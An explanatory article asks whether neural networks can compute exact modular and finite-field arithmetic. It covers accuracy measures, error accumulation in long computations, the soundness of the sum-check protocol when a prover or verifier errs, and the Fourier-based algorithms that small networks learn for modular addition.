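# Can neural networks learn exact finite-field and modular arithmetic reliably?

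## What is finite-field arithmetic, and what counts as computing it exactly?

Modular arithmetic replaces every result with its remainder on division by a fixed whole number q, called the modulus. On a clock, where q = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 14 leaves remainder 2. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and also divide by anything except zero. The usual example is the set of remainders modulo a prime. Much of modern cryptography uses this kind of arithmetic, as do protocols that let a weak computer check the work of a strong one. Ordinary software does it quickly and correctly. Neural networks, which learn from examples, have had much more mixed results, and how good those results look depends heavily on the definition of "exactly".

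### Remainders, fields and polynomials

When q = 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6. Then 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and 5 × 4 = 6, because 20 leaves remainder 6. A running total drops by 7 whenever it reaches or passes 7. This wrap-around makes 6 and 0 neighbors, so adding 1 to a single term can change a sum from 6 to 0.

Most experiments on neural networks and remainders use one task, modular addition. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) defines it as taking N integers between 0 and q − 1 and outputting the remainder when their sum is divided by q. With 64 random integers and q = 257, the sum averages 8,192, so 257 must be subtracted about 32 times to get the remainder.

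Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1. Trying each remainder in turn shows that the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. So 4 divided by 3 is 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6. Multiplying back confirms this, since 6 × 3 = 18 leaves 4. Every remainder except zero has an inverse when the modulus is a prime p. This fails modulo 6, where 2 has no inverse because its multiples leave only 0, 2 and 4.

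There are also fields with 2^k elements, which suit computers because each element can be written as a string of k bits. For k > 1, these fields differ from the remainders modulo 2^k, where 2 has no inverse. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, the US specification of a widely used cipher, uses the field with 256 elements and treats each byte as a polynomial whose eight coefficients are 0 or 1. Addition is bitwise XOR, which adds each pair of bits modulo 2 without carrying, so 01010111 plus 10000011 is 11010100. To multiply two bytes, one multiplies their polynomials and takes the remainder after dividing by the fixed polynomial x⁸ + x⁴ + x³ + x + 1.

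Polynomials matter in prime fields too. In the sum-check protocol, for instance, a verifier tests a claimed total by evaluating polynomials at random field elements. The efficient way to evaluate one is Horner's rule, which rewrites the polynomial in nested form. Take 2x³ + 5x + 4 modulo 7 at x = 3. In nested form this is ((2x + 0)x + 5)x + 4, and the calculation runs from the inside out:

- start with the leading coefficient, 2
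- 2 × 3 + 0 = 6
- 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 = 2
- 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 = 3

The value is 3. A polynomial of degree d takes d multiplications and d additions.

If the first multiplication had come out as 5 instead of 6, the next two lines would become 5 × 3 + 5 = 6 and 6 × 3 + 4 = 1, and the answer would be wrong. Each later step multiplies the error by x, and in a field the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero, so a single error always reaches the final answer unless x is 0. With a large modulus, an intermediate value that is off by one can put the final result anywhere in the range. In ordinary numerical work, by contrast, a slightly wrong input to a stable calculation usually gives a slightly wrong output.

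### The networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest kind in common use is the multilayer perceptron. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, write a two-layer version as F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). The network multiplies the input, a list of numbers, by a matrix W₁, sets every negative entry of the result to zero (the ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. The parameters are the entries of W₁ and W₂.

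A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In the standard set-up of Kikuchi and colleagues, each of the N numbers is one token. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer in a stack then mixes information between the vectors (the attention step) and passes each one through a small multilayer perceptron. A final layer scores every possible answer, and the model outputs the one with the highest score.

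Several of the larger experiments use a second method, the angular embedding, to represent inputs and outputs. It places the number t on a circle at the angle 2πt/q, so that 0 and q − 1 are neighbors, as they are in modular arithmetic. The network outputs a point in the plane, which a fixed formula converts to an angle and then to the nearest whole number. Rounding can correct larger errors when q is small, because the numbers are farther apart on the circle. They are 1.4 degrees apart when q = 257, but less than 0.0004 degrees apart when q = 974,269, the largest modulus in these experiments.

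Training adjusts the parameters to fit examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, and gradient descent works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, give a typical recipe for modular addition: a four-layer transformer, 10 million distinct sums, 250 sums per step, about three hours on one graphics processor. They then measured accuracy on held-out data, here 100,000 random sums that were absent from the training set. Held-out data matter because a network can memorize its training examples without picking up the rule. (Sometimes the rule arrives long after the memorizing, a phenomenon called grokking.)

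If the training examples and later inputs come from the same probability distribution, a low average loss on enough training examples makes a low average loss on later inputs likely. This theoretical guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure a correct output for any particular input.

### Four standards of exactness

Papers on this subject use "accuracy" to mean very different things. The loosest measure is tolerance accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the output lies within a fraction τ of the modulus q from the right answer. Distance wraps around the modulus, so the distance between an output ŷ and the right answer y is the smaller of |ŷ − y| and q − |ŷ − y|. With q = 257 and τ = 5%, an output may miss by up to 12 in either direction, so 25 of the 257 possible answers count as correct and random guessing scores about 10%. With q = 974,269 and τ = 0.5%, 9,743 answers still count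 as correct.

Saxena and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to attack Learning with Errors, a cryptographic problem that hides a secret behind noisy modular sums. Even a rough prediction of the sums can be enough to recover the secret, so the measure suits their purpose, but it is wrong for anyone who needs the exact sum.

Exact-match accuracy counts only outputs that equal the right answer, so it can be much lower than accuracy within a tolerance. For sums of 64 terms modulo 257, after training on a million examples, Kikuchi and colleagues report that 98.1% of outputs had an error within 5% of the modulus, but only 81.1% were exactly right. Most of the wrong answers were therefore near misses, which are useless in a longer calculation, as the Horner example shows.

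Exact-match accuracy is still an average-case measure, because the test inputs are drawn at random. A stricter standard requires a correct answer for every input in a finite range, such as all pairs of remainders modulo 113. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) call this kind of worst-case requirement exact learning, a concept they take from a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin. While ordinary training aims to make the average loss small, exact learning aims to make the largest loss over all inputs small. They point out that this is equivalent to doing well under every possible distribution of inputs, because a distribution may put all its weight on one bad input.

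When the range is small, exactness can be checked by testing every input. Two terms modulo 113 give only 12,769 pairs. Two terms modulo 974,269 give about 9.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take eleven days to check at a million per second. Sixteen terms modulo 257 give about 3.6 × 10³⁸ inputs, far too many to check, and Saxena and colleagues estimate that their training data covered less than one part in 10³⁰ of them. Establishing exactness in such cases requires a proof. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble of two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite width, learns with high probability to carry out ordinary binary addition and multiplication exactly. For 10-bit addition, it needs just 40 training examples. However, those examples spell out the individual steps of the algorithm rather than giving sums with their answers, and the output is rounded after each step.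 The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can in principle reach exactness, but it doesn't describe the networks in the experiments above.

That theorem also fixes the number of bits in advance. Schoolbook addition has no such limit, since the same few rules work for numbers of any length. Correctness at every input size is the most demanding standard, and no finite amount of testing can establish it. For example, Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same small operation repeatedly along the input, in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). They reported that it had learned to multiply binary numbers in a way that generalized perfectly, "at least as far as we were able to test", which was about 2,000 bits.

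A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found many inputs on which such networks fail. Their addition models got more than 99% of long random sums right, counting a single wrong digit as failure. But they typically failed on sums with long carries, such as 999,999,999,999 + 1, which carries through twelve places. Most of the decimal models were wrong more than half the time once a carry passed seven to nine digits. On random binary inputs, a carry runs for k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a carry of more than 20 places almost never appears in training or testing. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. The models then handled carries of 20 digits but failed at 30. In multiplication, a model with under 1% error on random 100-digit numbers could get 2 × 2 right but get it wrong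 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

A model can score well on random inputs and still fail consistently on a whole class of inputs if that class is rare enough. This reasoning also applies to modular arithmetic and newer architectures, although the example here used ordinary integers and a decade-old architecture.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a network has a true error rate e on random inputs. The chance that it passes n independent random tests without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, so n tests without a mistake put the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a million such tests, the error rate could still be about 3 in a million. Price and colleagues' carry failures, at a rate of 2⁻²⁰ or about one in a million, are rare enough that a million random tests could miss them.

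Published tests are often weaker than this. Making no errors on a held-out set of 100,000 examples is still consistent with a true error rate of 3 in 100,000. Rounding can also conceal errors in the test itself. Kikuchi and colleagues tested on a million sums and rounded accuracy to one decimal place, so a score of 100.0% could include up to about 500 errors.

An error rate of 3 in a million sounds excellent, and for a single sum it is. But field arithmetic rarely stops at one operation. Evaluating a polynomial of degree 500,000 by Horner's rule takes a million of them. If each operation fails with probability e, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one error in M operations is

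1 − (1 − e)^M

For e = 3 in a million and M = 1,000,000, this comes to about 95%. A network could therefore pass a million tests without a mistake and still be very likely to get a million-step computation wrong.

| Error rate per operation | 100 operations | 10,000 operations | 1,000,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
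| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

To keep the chance of any error in a million operations to 1%, the error rate must be at most about 1 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, being confident of that rate from testing alone takes about 300 million tests with no errors.

The independence assumption may not hold. Most of these networks are deterministic once trained, so each gets a fixed set of inputs wrong every time. Independence then means that each operation receives fresh random operands, like those in the test. A real computation may keep reusing the same few values, in which case it may hit a bad input constantly or never. If the operands at each step follow the test distribution, the chance of at least one error can't exceed M times e, however the errors cluster, but it may be far lower than the formula gives.

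If the inputs don't follow the test distribution, neither the 3/n rule nor the formula applies. The extreme case is an opponent who picks the inputs, which is normal in cryptography. Such an opponent needs only one input on which the network fails, and can look for it where Price and colleagues did.

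## How exact must the arithmetic be in a proof protocol?

In a proof protocol, one party supplies numbers to support a claim, and the other decides whether to accept it. The first party may want a false claim accepted. These protocols use finite-field arithmetic, and the harm a wrong number does depends mostly on which party computed it.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim, such as the result of a long calculation, and a verifier with little computing power checks it. The verifier sends random questions, called challenges, that the prover can't predict. After one or more rounds, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

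A protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim, except with small probability, whatever the prover does. That probability is the soundness error. Cryptographers often give it in bits, so an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is 100 bits of security. (Protocols that rely on cryptography promise soundness only against provers with limited computing power.)

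Completeness assumes that both the prover and the verifier compute correctly. Soundness assumes this only of the verifier, so arithmetic errors by the prover can't make a protocol unsound, but errors by the verifier can.

### Why a random point exposes a wrong polynomial

Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and each point r where it equals zero contributes a factor (X − r), so there can be at most d such points. If the field has |F| elements, evaluating both polynomials at a random point therefore fails to distinguish them with probability at most d/|F|. Modulo 7, for example, 5X + 6 and 6X + 6 agree only at X = 0.

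The argument works only over a field. The integers modulo 8 are not a field, because 2 has no inverse. Modulo 8, X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7).

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends the result to several variables. Two different polynomials agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of points, where d is now the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term.

Proof protocols turn data into polynomials so that a random check can catch a single wrong entry. Suppose a list has a million entries and one of them is wrong. A few random spot checks of the list will almost certainly miss it. But a polynomial of degree below a million passes through the whole list, and changing one entry changes that polynomial everywhere except at fewer than a million points. In a field with 2¹²⁴ elements, a check at one random point misses the change with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. An honest mistake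 changes the polynomial in the same way, so the protocols reject small accidental errors as reliably as large deliberate ones.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan proves a claim about a total. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over all inputs in which each of its n variables is 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so with 20 variables the verifier would need about a million evaluations to compute the total alone. With the prover's help it needs one. (Many computations can be rewritten as such sums, a step called arithmetization.)

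The protocol has one round per variable. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in that variable, with the earlier variables fixed at the verifier's past challenges and the later ones summed over 0 and 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. It then picks a random field element as the challenge, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next claim. After the last round, every variable has a value, and the verifier evaluates g at that point.

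Modulo 7, the polynomial g = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3 has the values 3, 3, 5 and 6 at the four 0/1 inputs. These values add up to 17, which is 3 modulo 7.

1. The prover claims that the total is 3.
2. Summing over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives (2X + 3) + (3X + 3), so the prover sends 5X + 6. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 4. They add up to 10 = 3, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks the challenge 4. The value there is 5 × 4 + 6 = 26 = 5, so the new claim is that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 5.
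4. The prover sends g(4, X) = 4X + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 1, which add up to 5.
5. The verifier picks the challenge 2, where 4X + 4 has the value 12 = 5.
6. The verifier computes g(4, 2) = 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 = 5. The two values match, and it accepts.

Now suppose the honest prover makes a mistake in step 2 and sends 5X + 5. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 3, which add up to 1 instead of 3, so the verifier rejects even though the claimed total is correct. Modulo an odd prime, this check catches any single wrong coefficient, because an error of c shifts the sum by 2c in the constant term and by c in any other term. Errors in two coefficients can cancel in the sum, but the polynomial is still wrong, and a later check will almost certainly fail if the field is large.

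A dishonest prover has to send polynomials that match its false claims. Suppose it claims a total of 4 and sends 6X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. This polynomial agrees with the true one, 5X + 6, only at 0. The verifier picks 4, where the false polynomial has the value 2 and the true one has the value 5, so the prover now has to defend another false claim. It sends 5X + 2, which passes the check and agrees with the true 4X + 4 only at 2. The final check therefore fails unless the verifier happens to pick 2, in which case it accepts the false total.

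The liar has one lucky challenge in seven in each round, and therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (6/7)² = 13/49, or about 27%. For n variables and degree at most d in each, the standard bound is

soundness error ≤ nd/|F|

which here gives 2/7, or 29%. As Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, set out, the bound adds up a chance of d/|F| from each round, and a prover who follows the protocol on a true claim always succeeds.

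### The fields in use

A soundness error of 27% is useless, so real protocols use much larger fields. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) used the field of integers modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 to check the output of neural networks running on an untrusted server. They report a soundness error below 2⁻³⁰ for practical networks. This bound is much weaker than the field size suggests because its numerator grows with the number of neurons and inputs checked together.

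Newer systems often do most of their arithmetic in a smaller field, for speed, and draw the challenges from an extension of it. The elements of an extension field are polynomials with coefficients in the small field, much as AES treats a byte as a polynomial with eight coefficients. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes this approach to prove which text a language model produced. Its data are remainders modulo the 31-bit prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, known as KoalaBear, and its challenges come from extensions of degree 4 and 8, with about 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ elements. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses an extension of the 64-bit prime field Goldilocks for a similar purpose. Other systems work directly in prime fields of about 255 bits, where a single element can hold any intermediate value. Solberg gives zkLLM and zkGPT, two earlier systems for language models, as examples.

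The bound for 20 variables and degree 3 is 60/|F|:

| Field | Elements | Sum-check soundness error, at most about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoalaBear | 2³¹ | 2⁻²⁵ | data in Solberg |
| Remainders modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 | 2⁶¹ | 2⁻⁵⁵ | Ghodsi and colleagues |
| Goldilocks | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁵⁸ | base field in Song |
| KoalaBear, degree-4 extension | 2¹²⁴ | 2⁻¹¹⁸ | sum-check challenges in Solberg |
| Goldilocks, degree-3 extension | 2¹⁹² | 2⁻¹⁸⁶ | Song |
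| Large prime fields | about 2²⁵⁵ | 2⁻²⁴⁹ | zkLLM, zkGPT |

How small the error should be depends on what an attacker could gain from a forged proof. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) set targets for systems that prove the correct execution of blocks on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The targets were 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of 2026. An attacker who can forge such a proof can create tokens from nothing or steal funds. Provable security matters because many of these systems relied on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers had recently disproved. According to Kadianakis, a system advertised at 100 bits might really have 80.

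### When the prover slips

When an honest prover makes a mistake, the verifier rejects a true claim, which is a nuisance but makes the mistake visible. Solberg tested this on small models by corrupting each message of a proof in turn, and also by shifting single internal values by one. The verifier rejected every such proof, as required.

A trained network that wrote the messages would have to produce 80 field elements correctly, because each of the 20 rounds sends a polynomial of degree 3, which has four coefficients. If the network gets each element right with probability a, and errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability a⁸⁰. That is 92% when a is 99.9%, but only 20% when a is 98%. Kikuchi and colleagues measured an exact-match accuracy of 81.1% for sums of 64 terms modulo 257. At that accuracy, about one proof in 19 million would be right.

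Extension fields make this harder. An element of the degree-4 extension consists of four 31-bit numbers, so the 80 elements contain up to 320 numbers. With 99.9% accuracy on each number, the whole proof is right 73% of the time. With 98% accuracy, it is right about once in 600 attempts.

The prover can try again, but only with fresh challenges. A dishonest prover that could revise a message after seeing the challenge could usually fit a false polynomial to it. Each fresh attempt also gives a dishonest prover another chance to pass, so allowing k attempts multiplies the soundness error by at most k. Ten attempts reduce security by about 3 bits, and a million reduce it by about 20. A million attempts still leave 98 bits in the degree-4 extension, but they would raise the soundness error to nearly 3% in the 31-bit field.

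Most deployed protocols already let a prover make repeated attempts. They use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, a function that scrambles any input into a short string of bits. The prover hashes all messages so far and uses the result as the next challenge, so it can write the whole proof alone. A dishonest prover can therefore try different messages in private until the hash gives a favorable challenge. Bitan and colleagues show that with Q hash evaluations, the soundness error is at most about Q times the error of a single round, plus a small term for hash collisions. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service, including abandoned and retried proofs, and still aims for an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. That allowance already covers an honest prover that discards a few bad drafts.

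Song also sets a target for completeness: an honest service may fail to produce a proof at most once in 2²⁰ responses, or about one in a million. Meeting this in a single attempt would require an error rate of about one in 84 million for each of the 80 elements. If the service can retry independently, it can meet the target with six attempts at 99.9% accuracy per element, or 63 at 98%.

Those retries may not be independent. The first sum-check message depends only on g, so new challenges don't change it. A deterministic network that gets this message wrong once will get it wrong on every attempt unless something else in its input changes.

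Failed proofs can also do some harm, even though the verifier accepts no false claim. An opponent who chooses the statements can look for ones on which the prover always fails, which is presumably why Song's target covers maliciously designed prompts. If the protocol is supposed to keep the prover's data secret, failures may also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds can depend on that data.

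### Whole answers or single operations

The figure of 80 elements assumes that the network outputs each element directly. This leaves few chances for error, but makes each output very hard to compute. In the first of 20 rounds, the message's value at a single point such as X = 2 is a sum of 524,288 values of g. The network would have to produce this modular sum in one go, while the sums in the experiment with 81.1% accuracy had 64 terms.

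A network could instead carry out every addition and multiplication, as ordinary software does. This makes each step easy but requires far more steps. To write its messages, the prover evaluates g at four values of the open variable for every 0/1 assignment of the remaining variables, which takes about 4.2 million evaluations over the 20 rounds. If each evaluation takes two multiplications and its result is then added to a running total, the proof needs about 12.6 million operations. For the whole proof to be right 92% of the time, the error rate per operation can be at most about one in 160 million. A network with an error rate of 3 in a million, which could pass a million random tests without a mistake, would make an average of about 38 errors per proof.

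So 99.9% accuracy is quite good if measured per finished field element, but hopeless if measured per operation. Readers can't tell much about a network's usefulness as a prover from its reported accuracy unless they know which was measured.

In either case, the prover can retry with less computation by applying the verifier's check to each message before sending it, and redoing only that message if the check fails. This does not weaken soundness, because the retries happen before the challenge is picked. At 98% accuracy per element, a message of four coefficients is right 92% of the time. If the check caught every error and the retries were independent, the prover would generate about 22 messages for a full proof, instead of making about five complete attempts.

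### When the verifier slips

Suppose a verifier adds 48 of the 49 pairs of remainders modulo 7 correctly (98%) but computes 6 + 4 as 4 instead of 3. In the worked example, a prover can now claim the false total 4 and send the true first message, 5X + 6. The values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 4, which the verifier adds to get 4, so the check passes. The prover can be honest from then on. Every later check passes with the challenges 4 and 2, and with most other challenges, so the verifier accepts the false total most of the time.

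The larger field doesn't help, because a dishonest prover can choose the coefficients that go into this check and search for ones that the verifier handles badly, without needing a lucky challenge. Average accuracy on random inputs doesn't protect against such a search, as Price and colleagues showed for ordinary addition using long carries.

The final check differs because the verifier picks the point at random. Suppose a network evaluates g at that point and exact software does everything else. If the network is wrong on a fraction e of all points, a false claim passes with probability at most nd/|F| + e. For e = 3 in a million, this guarantees only about 18 bits of security, however large the field is. Fiat-Shamir weakens security further because a dishonest prover can keep trying until the network gets the point wrong, and a few hundred thousand attempts might be enough.

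A verifier can also do all its arithmetic correctly but leave out a check. This is a danger in small fields, where wrap-around can make an equation hold modulo p although it is false for whole numbers. Solberg's verifier therefore enforces bounds that keep the quantities involved below p. In one test, it rejected a forged proof that relied on wrap-around, but accepted the same proof after a single bound was removed from both the prover and the verifier.

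Bitan and colleagues show that the protocol can work over the real and complex numbers with the verifier checking only that two values are nearly equal. The guarantee is weaker than in the exact protocol. Over the real numbers, the error that the prover can hide in the total may grow exponentially with the number of variables times the degree. The protocol still provides a guarantee because a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere on an interval can be tiny on only a small part of it.

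Nothing like this holds for remainders. If a ≠ 0, the difference aX + b takes every value in a prime field exactly once, so for about 10% of challenges its distance from zero is at most 5% of the modulus, however wrong the original claim was. In each round, a verifier with a 5% tolerance would give a dishonest prover about a 10% chance of a challenge that hides the error. Over 20 rounds, the prover would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such challenge, and could answer honestly from then on. High tolerance accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network can do either job.

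### Hashes and commitments

The verifier often can't hold all the data that a claim refers to, so the prover first commits to it, usually with a Merkle tree. The prover hashes blocks of data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash or a short list is left. To reveal a block later, the prover sends it with the neighboring hashes along the path to the top, and the verifier recomputes the hashes on that path. Changing one bit of a block completely changes its hash and every hash above it.

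Hashes must be computed exactly. If the prover gets one bit wrong, the path no longer matches or the later challenges come out differently, and the verifier rejects. If the verifier's own hashing is faulty, it will mostly reject good proofs, but the danger is again an opponent who searches for errors to exploit. The method depends on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash. If a network computed the hashes, a liar would only need to find two different blocks for which the network gives the same output, and could then commit to one and reveal the other.

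Solberg's verifier also does a lot of hashing. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it performs 11.0 million multiplications in the degree-4 extension and runs the core function of BLAKE3, a standard hash, 4.22 million times. Each run takes nearly 800 operations on 32-bit words, or about 3.3 billion in total. A network that carried out these operations one by one would need an error rate of about one in 330 billion operations to have a 99% chance of making no errors. The existing software checks the whole proof in 19 seconds on one processor core.

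## How do small networks learn modular addition, and are they then exact?

Modular addition is about the easiest task in finite-field arithmetic, and researchers have studied how networks learn it more closely than any other. When the modulus is around 100, they can check whether a network is exact by testing it on every possible sum.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues made tables for operations such as x + y and x / y modulo 97. They trained a small transformer on a random share of each table and tested it on the rest. Each remainder was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to learn the structure from the training entries.

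The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of a modular division table. The network fitted that half in under 1,000 steps, which normally means that learning is over. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. The paper calls this late jump grokking.

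The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues saw grokking for every operation their networks could learn, as long as the training share was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, the two accuracies rose closer together. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, when the training share was around 25–30%, each percentage point less of training data raised the median number of steps by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training five to eight times as long.

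### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered such a network, a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network places numbers on a circle, as the angular embedding does, but it found this representation in training. It can also go around the circle more than once: for a whole number k, called the frequency, the remainder a gets the angle 2πka/p. Adding two remainders then means adding two angles. Wrap-around needs no extra step, because adding p to a total adds k full turns and leaves the direction unchanged. The calculation has four steps, where A, B and C are the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c:

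1. The embedding turns a and b into cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B, for a few different frequencies.
2. The attention step and the perceptron multiply these values and combine the products, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each candidate c, the output layer computes cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. Since cos C and sin C are constants for a given c, this is only a weighted sum.
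4. The output layer also adds up the results for all frequencies, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest total.

The score of candidate c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The algorithm is exact as a formula. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the correct answer is c = 37, which makes a + b − c = 113, so every cosine equals 1. For any other candidate, k(a + b − c) is never a multiple of p, because p is prime, so every cosine is below 1.

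Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. For the main network, the formula (with a fitted weight for each frequency) explained 95% of the variation in the scores. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing. When they instead removed everything else from the scores, the test loss fell by 70%, so the part of the network that the formula doesn't describe was mostly noise.

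### Why one frequency is not enough

With a single frequency and modulus p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. The gap is only 0.0015 for any frequency, and it shrinks as the modulus grows, at about 20/p². For frequency k = 14, the closest wrong answers are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

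A second frequency can rule those rivals out. At k = 35, a number 8 away from the right answer scores −0.99. Numbers 16 away still do well at both frequencies, however, so the gap stays small until other frequencies join in. With equal weights, the scores come out as follows:

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score | Distance of that wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
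| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 48 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.590 | 16 | 2.41 |

So five frequencies make the smallest gap about 1,600 times as wide as one frequency does. The network needs this because its scores are noisy. If the formula explains 95% of their variation, the unexplained part has a typical size of about 0.36 on the scale of the table. That would swamp a gap of 0.0015, or even one of 0.045, but it is small next to 2.41. (The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, so these figures are only a rough guide to its own margins.)

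Because the network outputs the answer with the highest score, noise smaller than the gap between the top two scores doesn't change the output. A network built from approximate cosines can therefore give exactly right answers.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives the name Clock to the algorithm above and shows that similar networks often use a different one, called Pizza. The two differ in step 2. Instead of multiplying coordinates, a Pizza network starts by adding the two points on the circle:

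cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

The same holds for the sines, so the combined point lies in the direction (A + B)/2, halfway between the two inputs. The later layers recover A + B from that direction. The factor cos((A − B)/2) scales the signal, which nearly vanishes when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the center. With p = 113, the factor can fall to 0.014. The affected pairs differ from one frequency to another, so a network with several frequencies can still add them correctly.

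Small changes in the set-up determine which algorithm a network learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that the learned algorithm switches sharply between Clock and Pizza as the network's width and attention strength vary. Many networks also run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how much damage the weak factor does in a two-layer perceptron that squares its hidden values. There the factor appears squared, and the main part of the score splits into three cosines:

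cos²((A − B)/2) cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(A + B − C) + ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2B − C)

If the network uses all frequencies equally, each term adds up to a spike at a single candidate. One spike is at a + b, and the others, at 2a and 2b, are half as tall. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the tallest spike is at the right answer, 12, and the smaller ones are at 6 and 18. The right answer always scores highest, so a perfectly balanced network of this kind makes no mistakes.

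*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a single account of both Clock and Pizza networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together determine any number from 0 to 14. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a frequency can serve a similar purpose. At k = 14 the angle completes a turn every 113/14 ≈ 8.07 numbers, so it acts much like a remainder modulo 8. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a scattered set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all of these sets. Huang and Li (2025) report in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that the number of frequencies this method needs grows only with the logarithm of p.

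The choice between these accounts matters less for exactness than for understanding networks, because in all of them the network picks the answer with the highest sum of waves. An error occurs only when noise or a weak signal closes the gap between the correct answer's sum and the next highest.

### Exact weights without training

One can also write down weights that work. Huang and Li prove that a network needs only two hidden neurons if it uses the sine function instead of the ReLU. One neuron can compute sin(2π(a + b)/p), and the other, shifted by a quarter turn, can compute cos(2π(a + b)/p). The output layer then does step 3. This network adds every pair correctly, and longer sums too, though its single frequency leaves only a narrow gap.

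For ordinary perceptrons, Andrey Gromov gave a formula in 2023, which Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, restates and tests. Neuron number i uses frequency i and two random shifts, φ and ψ. Its weights are

- cos(2πia/p − φ) for the first input
- cos(2πib/p − ψ) for the second input
- cos(2πic/p − φ − ψ) for each candidate answer c

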